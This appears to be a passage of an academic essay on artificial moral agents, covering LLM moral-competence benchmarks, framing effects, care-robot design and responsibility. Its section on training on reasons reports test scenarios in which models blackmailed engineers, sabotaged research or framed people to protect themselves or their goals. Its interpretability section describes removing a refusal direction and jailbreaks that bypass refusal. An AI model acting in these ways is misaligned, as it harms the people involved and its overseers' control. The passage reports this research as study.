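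Most later tests had the same limitation. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, but only 48 percent required a justification. Three quarters compared the model with a reference standard, usually human judgement, and 96 percent used fixed cases that might already be in a newer model's training data. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. A care robot would need to do that constantly, because someone may refuse without explaining why.

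### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a better kind of test in Nature in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026) that people who speak of AI "moral expertise" assume an ability that nobody has a test for. People often prefer a model's moral reasoning to a person's, and some prefer it to the New York Times's ethics column, but these preferences are evidence only of performance, as passing the Moral Turing Test would be.

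Haas and colleagues call the difficulty with such tests the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes how a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Training data drawn from most of the internet probably includes every standard dilemma, along with commentary on it.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases where imitation is likely to give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a man both the father and the genetic half-brother of a child, as can happen when his own father donates the sperm. The relationships resemble incest, but nobody has committed it. A model that relied on the resemblance might condemn the donation for the wrong reason.

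Passing an adversarial test rules out only the kind of imitation it was designed to catch. To get positive evidence of competence, testers have to change one detail at a time and see whether the model's verdict changes when it should. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. It should ignore whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. It should also give the same answer when the format changes, but Haas and colleagues report that models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended. They add that a single answer key is not enough because moral norms differ between cultures.

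Competence in this sense is less than intrinsic meaning, since the care robot could pass all of these tests even if its states were about danger only because engineers interpret them that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a stronger sense of "moral competence" that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current models have it. An enactivist would want at least that much, and changing the details of a story couldn't show that a model has it.

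### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues had already tested one part of competence, noticing the facts that matter. They gave 12 published moral vignettes to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) and to members of the public. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgement and named any missing information. Then 590 other people, who were not required to have specialist training in ethics, compared pairs of responses.

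No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at identifying relevant features, 0.33 on a log-odds scale. This can be converted into the chance that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one:

e^0.33 / (1 + e^0.33) = 0.58

In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new stories. They removed morally loaded words such as "steal" and hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time, 586 assessors rated three of the models below ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at −0.35, meaning it would win about 41 percent of comparisons. The published vignettes had apparently made the task easier for the models by leaving out irrelevant facts.

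But the assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than other people. Training in ethics may not help people notice what matters in everyday life, or the assessors may have been responding to style. The researchers had selected the best human response to each story, which made the models' task harder.

A later study largely reversed the result about noise. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that his group built 1,000 cases and compared the features newer models identified with and without distractions. Irrelevant details and surrounding chat made little difference to capable models, although they badly confused one with only half a billion parameters. Lazar allows that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones. Even so, the 2025 failure doesn't look like a permanent limit of networks. The newer result also counts against Stahl's view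 that a machine without meaning couldn't tell which facts were relevant.

Interpreting a moral situation is still easier in text than in life, because the writer of a vignette has already put the scene into words. The EgoNormia benchmark uses first-person video instead, and vision-language models scored far below people on it. Lazar's group found many of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions ambiguous and is building a replacement from 190 labelled clips, so it is too early to say how well models interpret moral situations from video.

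Other tests assess the reasoning as well as the features. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues created *MOREBENCH* (2025), a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria. Some criteria require a response to, for example, mention a particular stakeholder or explain a trade-off, and others describe things it should avoid. Another language model checked which criteria each response met. On the 500 public dilemmas, the reasoning traces of 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, met an average of 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. They met only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another. The scores for weighing ranged from 27 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65 percent for the larger Qwen3 model.

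Models that had learned to sound harmless without learning to reason would be likely to show that gap. However, developers often release only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, so some low scores may reflect what the summary left out. People also find the criteria hard to meet. Specialists' 500-word answers, which were meant to be excellent, averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write criteria for good answers to 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, rather than answer them. The automated judge then looked for the philosophers' points in each model's criteria.

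| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's criteria (%) | Score for its ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. They conclude that models reason about morality much better than the original scores suggested.

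The original scores were probably too low, but the small models' results make the new scores hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B, a weak model, captured nearly as many of the philosophers' points as GPT-5.4. Either moral knowledge is very easy to learn from text, or a long list of considerations will easily include most of what a philosopher would mention. A list can include both the patient's autonomy and her safety without settling which should prevail when she refuses her insulin.

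### Verdicts that change with the wording

Irrelevant details often affect models' moral decisions more than they should. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to the preprint. They were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, and more inclined to favour doing nothing in other moral dilemmas.

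A second study, with 490 participants, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias that people didn't show. A care robot with this bias might answer "no" when asked whether it should report a refusal, and "no" again when asked whether it should keep quiet. Those answers contradict each other, and no view about harm or autonomy could explain both.

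Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements were sensitive even to whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about language models' moral preferences couldn't be upheld.

In September 2026 Libert and colleagues reported a test of nine newer frontier models acting as agents in three simulated jobs. In one of them, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause serious harm. Both choices are defensible, so the researchers didn't mark either as correct. They wrote each scenario in five ways without changing any relevant fact, and they raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby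 school. Each model went through 10,500 trials.

A model with a coherent policy should act equally often whichever wording it is given, and as the harm grows, how often it acts should change in only one direction. None of the nine models met these and the other requirements across all three jobs. In the worst case, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

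A shift of 99 points means that the model acted almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, so the wording decided the outcome. An undecided model would have acted in about half of the trials under every wording. Wording affects people's choices too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 would die. That shift of 50 points hasn't led anyone to conclude that people's thoughts about death are meaningless. Libert and colleagues infer that language model agents may not yet be the kind of thing that can have aligned values at all, but three dilemmas can't support that inference.

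Other evidence also suggests a gap between models' general values and their particular judgements. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained at most 10 percent of the variation in their judgements about concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Lazar's group tested newer models by writing 100 ladders of seven statements, each a little more desirable than the last, and comparing every statement with 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model that prefers saving ten people to some other outcome should be at least as likely to prefer saving twenty. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, and a model that had only learned to predict text scored 10 percent.

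The low score may partly reflect how badly such a model follows instructions. But if the difference is real, it fits the view that the later stages of training do more than refine the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on preference fine-tuning in their argument that a model's states can acquire content.

### Training on reasons

Knowing what one ought to do is different from doing it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, is about whether models do what they ought to. Earlier tests had put models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

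The team first trained the model on similar situations in which an AI behaves well. They generated about 10,000 examples, roughly 30 million tokens, and kept only those where the AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then produced examples with the same good behaviour in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, and misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

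In the most interesting training data, a user described an ethical dilemma of their own and the AI gave careful advice, without facing any temptation itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

If the model had learned only to copy what an AI does in a given kind of situation, the examples that resembled the test should have helped most. Instead, what it learned from advising other people carried over to its own conduct. This is the best behavioural evidence in these studies against simple imitation. Similarly, we expect a person who has thought hard about why a friend shouldn't lie to an employer to become less willing to lie themselves.

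The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, though, because Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent even though the answers were still advice, so the quality of the answers mattered as much as their form.

Other results suggest that the model may have learned to play a better character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the story gave the AI a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. After such training, models still gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model isn't fully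 attached to the character.

An actor who consistently plays a good person still has a private life with other motives. A sceptic can say the model is also only acting, but it isn't clear that it has anything comparable behind the character. If it behaved well under every name and in every setting, there would be little reason to say it was only acting. It doesn't yet do that, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they didn't cover.

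### Finding harm inside a model

Behaviour leaves open what goes on between input and output. Researchers can look there by recording a model's activations, the numbers its units produce, while it reads different texts. A common method is to average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. Suppose a model had only two units:

average for harmful requests: (3, 2)

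average for harmless requests: (1, 2)

difference: (2, 0)

The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. If researchers add it to the activations for a harmless request, (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), which is what the later layers would normally receive for a harmful request.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models and found a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction could be the models' concept of harm, but it could equally be a switch that produces apologies without representing harm.

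In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which are clearest at different points in the processing of a request. Pushing a model along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its answer about whether the request was harmful. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction made it judge harmless requests harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place, so the model helped with requests it still represented as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on how it represented harmfulness.

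This is roughly the structure one would want in a moral agent. The model has a state that distinguishes harmful requests, and that state affects its judgements and persists when what the model is willing to do changes. This structure also allows a kind of weakness of will, in which a system classifies an act as harmful and performs it anyway.

Researchers already knew that training GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by breaking the model's activations into simpler features. The most important was a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the model trained on flawed code behave better. In ordinary text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious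 characters. So part of what governs the model's conduct seems to represent a type of speaker more than a moral concept, which fits the effect of changing Claude's name.

All of these methods rely on people to say which examples are harmful or malicious. Sorting requests into harmful and harmless to find a direction is a more elaborate version of holding bacon under the sensor of Ressler's network. But the causal tests, like those on Othello-GPT, also show that the model itself uses the state. They don't show what the state is about, which might be harm, what people call harmful, or the kind of request that developers train models to refuse.

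### Imitation, representation and meaning

The new vignettes and the step from giving advice to acting well count against "mere imitation" if that means repeating remembered answers. But it can also mean having learned the general patterns of human moral talk. Advice, stories and a constitution are all moral talk, so one would expect these results from a very good imitator of this kind.

The evidence for stable internal representations is stronger than the swings in behaviour suggest. Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harm that persisted when the model's willingness to help changed, whereas Libert and colleagues tested how models choose when harm conflicts with an instruction. A model could recognise the harm in a chemical leak however the leak is described and still have no settled way to weigh it against an order to wait. Models' low scores on MoReBench for weighing considerations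 fit this explanation. It remains a guess because nobody has yet shown it by measuring the representation and the decision in the same dilemmas, which would be easy to do.

Even if a model passed every test, the philosophical disagreement would remain. Searle could accept that a state for harm exists and controls behaviour, since he never denied that programs have internal states with effects. An enactivist would point out that nothing happens to the model if it misjudges the leak. For Dennett, there would be nothing to find beyond a reliable pattern of sensible moral behaviour. Defenders of teleosemantics would ask how the state came to be there, which a test of a finished model doesn't show.

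These studies also cannot show whether a network's state tracks harm or people's beliefs about harm, because in all of them the judgements of people, or of models trained on those judgements, determined what counted as harmful or as good reasoning.

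## What the dispute implies for building artificial moral agents

The designers of a robot for a nursing home's medicine round have to decide what it may do when a patient refuses a drug. The right design depends partly on which of the four positions is true, but the decision can't wait until philosophers agree on what the robot's states are about.

If neither architecture creates meaning of its own, the robot is an instrument and all the meaning in it belongs to people. Its designers should keep that meaning where people can check it. This favours written rules, because a physician can read a rule and correct a wrong entry, even though the rule means no more to the robot than a network weight does. Sceptics would also have a person decide whether the robot's refusal should stand.

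Designers who think training can give a network meaning would worry more about what the training rewards. To keep the robot from learning its raters' shared mistakes, they would base part of the reward on how patients fared and check the network for an internal state that tracks harm.

Enactivists would reply that neither measure makes anything matter to the robot. They would have to start with a robot that maintains itself, and a nursing home is a bad place to try one out because the robot's needs might compete with the patients'. They would agree with the sceptics that the home should buy a tool for the medicine round.

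A follower of Dennett would accept either architecture and would let designers give the robot more discretion as it proved reliable on a wider range of refusals.

### Where people's meaning enters a design

Engineers usually distinguish three approaches. A top-down design starts from a moral theory or a list of duties and derives a verdict for each case, for instance by adding up expected benefits and harms. A bottom-up design learns from cases. A hybrid does both. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan cite Ronald Arkin's design for military robots as a hybrid, because it builds in the rules of war as constraints and has a component that can make them stricter after a bad result. The Andersons' robots are also hybrids, since people define the duties and the program learns from ethicists' verdicts how to weigh them.

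| Design | Where human meaning enters | Who can inspect it | How it fails in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | The definitions of the symbols, and the rules | Anyone who can read the rules | No rule mentions what matters, so the robot applies one that doesn't fit |
| Bottom-up | The choice of cases, labels and rewards | Developers can read the data, but have to test the network to find out what it learned | The network treats the case like those it resembles in the training data |
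| Hybrid | All of these | Anyone can read the rules, but not the learned part | A sound rule receives a wrong description of the case |

Suppose a patient refuses a tablet because it is the wrong colour, and the pharmacy has in fact sent another patient's drug. The robot with written duties uses the physician's estimates for the drug she should be getting, so it calculates the harm of missing that drug and keeps reminding her to take the tablet. A network trained on many cases of confused patients complaining about their pills may treat her as confused too. In a hybrid, a learned component might classify her refusal as less than fully autonomous, and the robot would then challenge her by correctly applying a written rule to that classification.

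A language model would probably account for the possibility of a pharmacy error, because people have written about such errors. It covers many more cases than the Andersons' robots, but its designers can't list the cases it will miss.

Designs also differ in how well their decisions can be explained. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons insist on a readable principle because anyone can then examine the cases behind each clause. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor, wants an elderly person to be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine and get a plain answer. A robot with written rules can answer accurately by running them on the imagined case. A language model can give a more fluent answer, but it generates its prediction separately from its later action, so the two may not match.

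### Machines with more meaning of their own

Ressler thinks connectionist programmers could stop supplying the meaning if they changed their methods. They could keep the raw sensory input, but he would replace labelled outputs, such as the node for bacon, with control of a real or simulated body. We credit other people with the concept of bacon because of what they do, and he wants to judge machines the same way.

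Behaviour could still be mere imitation, so researchers would also have to find the structures in the network that produce the behaviour. They might misread those structures, but the mistake would be theirs, and we can make the same mistake about a person.

The network has to begin untrained, even in how to move the robot's limbs. Ressler expects the robot to flail at first, perhaps breaking equipment and injuring a researcher. It might never improve, because it isn't clear what would count as a reward or a punishment for it, and building in pleasure and pain would risk making its meaning come from the programmer again.

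Learning a moral concept this way could do terrible harm. Suppose one in 50 unreported refusals leads to serious harm, and the network needs 20 such cases to learn which refusals are dangerous. It would have to leave 20 × 50 = 1,000 refusals unreported, and 20 patients would be seriously harmed. A simulated ward would avoid this, and Ressler allows for simulated worlds. But someone would have to program what hurts a simulated patient, so the meaning would still come from humans, through the simulated world instead of the output nodes.

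Stahl says that understanding moral talk and taking part in it each require the other. People get into this circle by growing up in it. A computer would have to do something similar, which would require a body, emotions, a capacity to learn and the ability to deal with others as equals. Stahl doubts that anyone could program meaning in from the top down.

Current language-model agents fit Stahl's conditions better than Ressler's. They do more than activate labelled outputs, since they operate software and change their approach when something fails. Some also take in images and sound. But their training begins with vast amounts of human writing, which makes them very unlike Ressler's untrained network. Most also have no body.

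Agents built on language models have two points in their favour by Stahl's standard: nobody programmed the meanings of their words, and they discuss right and wrong with people every day. Human feedback during training also somewhat resembles socialisation. After release, though, developers usually keep the weights fixed. A model can use a correction later in the same conversation or save a note about it, but the correction doesn't change the model as it would change a child. Such agents also don't meet people as equals, since people can restart or retrain them at will. Researchers dispute whether anything in them amounts to an emotion.

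Stahl's approach looks more promising for a moral agent. Ressler wants to keep human meaning out, but consent and refusal exist only within human practices. A robot that developed its own concepts in isolation might have meaning that did not come from its programmer and still not understand that a patient who said no was refusing.

### Whether to build them at all

In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that none of the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents is good enough. A machine can work in a morally sensitive setting without making moral decisions. For example, a program called Corti analyses emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. They also argued that a machine doesn't need ethics just because it can hurt someone, since almost any machine can, even a toaster. Instead, they wanted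 engineers to make machines safe and restrict where those machines operate. Robbins later compared this approach to a dishwasher, which avoids the problems of a humanoid dishwashing robot by keeping the whole job inside a box.

Formosa and Ryan answer that safety isn't always enough. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it also won't rescue you if you fall in. A robot that allocates scarce medical care has to weigh one person's safety against another's. Safety can also conflict with other values. In their example of a patient who refuses medicine, a robot designed only for safety would try to make sure the patient always took it. Fabio Fossa, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a physically weak patient of sound mind whose robot safely continues to feed her after she decides to stop eating.

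Their case is strongest when there is no time to consult anyone, such as when a self-driving car has to brake in an emergency. There is usually more time after a missed dose. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, add that machines face such choices alone only if people decide to put them in that position. Governments don't have to use landmines just because they exist, and hospitals don't have to put robots in charge of triage.

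When the care robot brings in a person, however, it has already made a moral choice, because reporting the refusal is one of its two options. A home that has its robot report every refusal has ranked safety above the patient's choice for all patients. That could be a reasonable policy, especially if the home explains it on admission and lets people object. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice is therefore workable here, but it moves the moral decision from the robot to the managers.

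Sison and Redín also argue from Aristotle that machines can't be moral agents. They say a voluntary action begins in an agent who knows what they are doing, whereas a machine gets its goal from its designers, at most chooses the means, and can't depart from its algorithm. They classify its work as production, which we judge by the result, while human action reflects on the whole person. This doesn't show that trained networks can't be moral agents. Their algorithm contains no rule about refusals, and a brain can't depart from its physiology either. People's basic goals also come from outside them. The argument applies much better to a robot that only handles medicines, since doing one task well is not the same as being good.

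Sison and Redín reject artificial moral agents, but they agree with Formosa and Ryan that what a machine may do should depend on the context. Such machines can also be useful without being deployed. Winfield doubts that using them in the real world is wise, but builds simple ones to study what moral behaviour requires. The Andersons say that MedEthEx found a principle that was implicit in ethicists' judgements but that nobody had stated before.

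### Explaining decisions instead of making them

Formosa and Ryan take seriously the worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. One way to avoid this is to let the nurse decide and use AI to explain her decision. In medicine, an orthosis supports a part of the body, while a prosthesis replaces one. A moral orthosis would be a program that accompanies a person or a machine and explains their decisions. The proposal covers both because people may know little more about the real causes of their choices than engineers know about a network's. A program that had talked with a nurse for years might point out that she overrides more refusals towards the end of a shift.

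Sceptics could accept such a device, since it needs no more meaning of its own than a textbook does. But most actions have several plausible explanations, and if users reward the ones they like, training will favour flattering explanations over true ones. Engineers can test a machine's explanation by running the case again with a detail changed, which they can't do with the nurse. If the robot is said to have reported a refusal because the patient was confused, they can rerun the case with a clear-headed patient and see whether it still reports the refusal.

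### An agent that sets its own meanings

Suppose the care robot learns from how patients fare, and comes to group cancelled family visits with missed doses because patients often decline after both. It starts reporting cancelled visits to the doctor, although its designers never meant loneliness to count as harm. The robot may have detected a harm they overlooked, or it may no longer be doing the job they built it for. The designers can't find out which by comparing its verdicts with their own labels, because the two disagree in either case.

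Ryan Tonkens described a Kantian version of this conflict in 2009. For Kant, a moral agent is rational and free, and Tonkens took this to include being free to act wrongly. But he thought machine ethicists wanted a robot that always acts ethically, so they wouldn't want one that met Kant's standard. Building such a robot would also be wrong on Kant's principles, because its makers would be treating it merely as a means to human ends. If the robot applied those principles to itself, it would have to regard its existence as morally abhorrent.

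White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, replies that Kantian freedom means governing oneself by laws fit for a community in which everyone counts as an end, and that nothing prevents a machine from taking up that aim. If people create the machine in good conscience and let it exist as an end in itself, it has no reason for self-disgust. White also revives Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 argument that morality requires us to promote moral ends, not specifically human ones, so we might even have a duty to build moral machines if we could.

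White is right that creating such a machine needn't be wrong. Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means, and parents who hope for help on the farm don't wrong a child they also love for the child's own sake. But White accepts that these machines would have rights, and a nursing home that buys a robot to hand out pills doesn't want a new member of the moral community. White's answer also doesn't make the machine reliable. Versenyi conceded that a perfectly safe one would need "almost infinite knowledge" of what benefits or harms people in any conceivable situation. He proposed making machines morally like us instead, which would presumably leave them able to do wrong, as we are.

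Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's coauthors, wants machines that reason morally but have less freedom than people. He thinks today's care robots can manage with rules that programmers have derived from ethics, but that machines able to learn about any subject, including how people harm one another, will also need moral reasoning. Without it, they would use this knowledge to protect themselves even if that harmed others. He says their moral freedom should still never be absolute. People sometimes set aside what they know is right for their own advantage, and Rosas would build machines that can't. People would also guide the machines' moral learning as they guide children's.

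Rosas's machine would have no concern for itself. This deals with selfishness, but the problem with the robot that reports cancelled visits is its different idea of harm, not selfishness. An enactivist would also doubt that Rosas's machine is possible, because without concern for itself it would have no meaning of its own to reason with.

Adam Poulsen would instead let a robot use its own moral judgement only in settings that its designers have fixed in advance, and never at the expense of safety. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control when they are about to hit something. Such restrictions would limit the effects of a robot's mistaken idea of harm, but also of a correct idea that its designers hadn't thought of.

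Limits on a machine's actions needn't stop it from making moral judgements. A junior nurse may be convinced that a doctor is wrong but have no authority to change the prescription. She can still say so, record her objection and refuse to give the drug herself. Designers could likewise let a robot reach its own conclusions but restrict what it may do about them without a person's agreement.

### Written reasons and upbringing

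Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude. The constitution it published in January 2026 gives reasons for most of the conduct Anthropic wants and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Claude may disagree with an instruction and decline to follow it. But Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority, during the current stage of AI development, to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems.

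The document looks like a top-down design, but it works from the bottom up because developers use it in training, and no program looks up a clause when a user asks a question. Anyone can read it to learn what Anthropic intended, but not what the network learned. *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on reasons improved the model's conduct. This shows that the reasons had an effect, but not that the model holds them as its own.

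Claude's values clearly come from other people, as a child's do, but that doesn't settle whether they are Claude's own. Anthropic's commercial purpose doesn't settle it either, since someone whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery may come to love baking for its own sake.

A sceptic can still say that the child understands her parents' words while the model only processes them. If so, the model's values are derived in a way that the child's are not. But this conclusion follows from the general claim that networks have no meaning of their own, and it would apply equally if the model had picked up its values from novels. The constitution adds no new reason to accept that general claim.

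The clearest differences between raising a child and training a model come after the teaching. A child can learn from experience that her parents were wrong, while a model with fixed weights has little chance to learn from how its advice turned out. Parents' authority also ends, whereas a developer can retrain a model that rejects part of its constitution until it agrees, and can choose among many versions before releasing one. Anthropic says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but the company will decide when. These differences affect how independently a model can hold its values, which is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Designers could reduce the differences without changing the architecture, by letting models learn from consequences and by treating a model's objections as evidence about the constitution as well as about the model.

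### Who answers for the decision

If the sceptics are right, responsibility stays with people. When a robot with written duties accepts a dangerous refusal, the fault may lie with the physician who underestimated the harm, the designers who left out a duty or the home that relied on the robot too much. The Andersons see it as an advantage that their machines can't be blamed, because they want the blame to fall on the people who design and build them. Sison and Redín use Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. Someone who gets into the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy highway, against all advice, is responsible for a crash even though they didn't want one.

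Defenders of trained networks can agree that a state about harm may explain why the robot reported a refusal without making the robot answerable for it. They hold developers responsible for what they rewarded, including a false belief among the raters that the developers could have discovered. Enactivists would also hold people responsible for what today's robots do. If a robot maintained itself, its makers might have obligations to it as well as responsibility for what it does.

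On Dennett's approach, a robot could become responsible by degrees as it became able to understand criticism and change its conduct. That wouldn't excuse the people who put it on a ward too early. Stahl separates responsibility from moral agency entirely, and allows that there may be good reasons to hold a computer responsible even if it isn't a moral agent.

Several people may share responsibility for one decision. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of a robot to the owner of a dog, who can be responsible for what it does without fully controlling it. They also discuss a compulsory tax or insurance scheme for users of self-driving cars, which would pay for the damage but might not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

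Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no real control. Suppose a care home requires a nurse to approve every decision, and its robots send her 120 in an eight-hour shift. That leaves her at most four minutes for each. If she also knows only what the robot tells her about a refusal, she has no grounds to doubt its advice, and she would take the blame for a decision she hadn't really made. The home would do better to send her fewer cases and give her time to talk to the patient.
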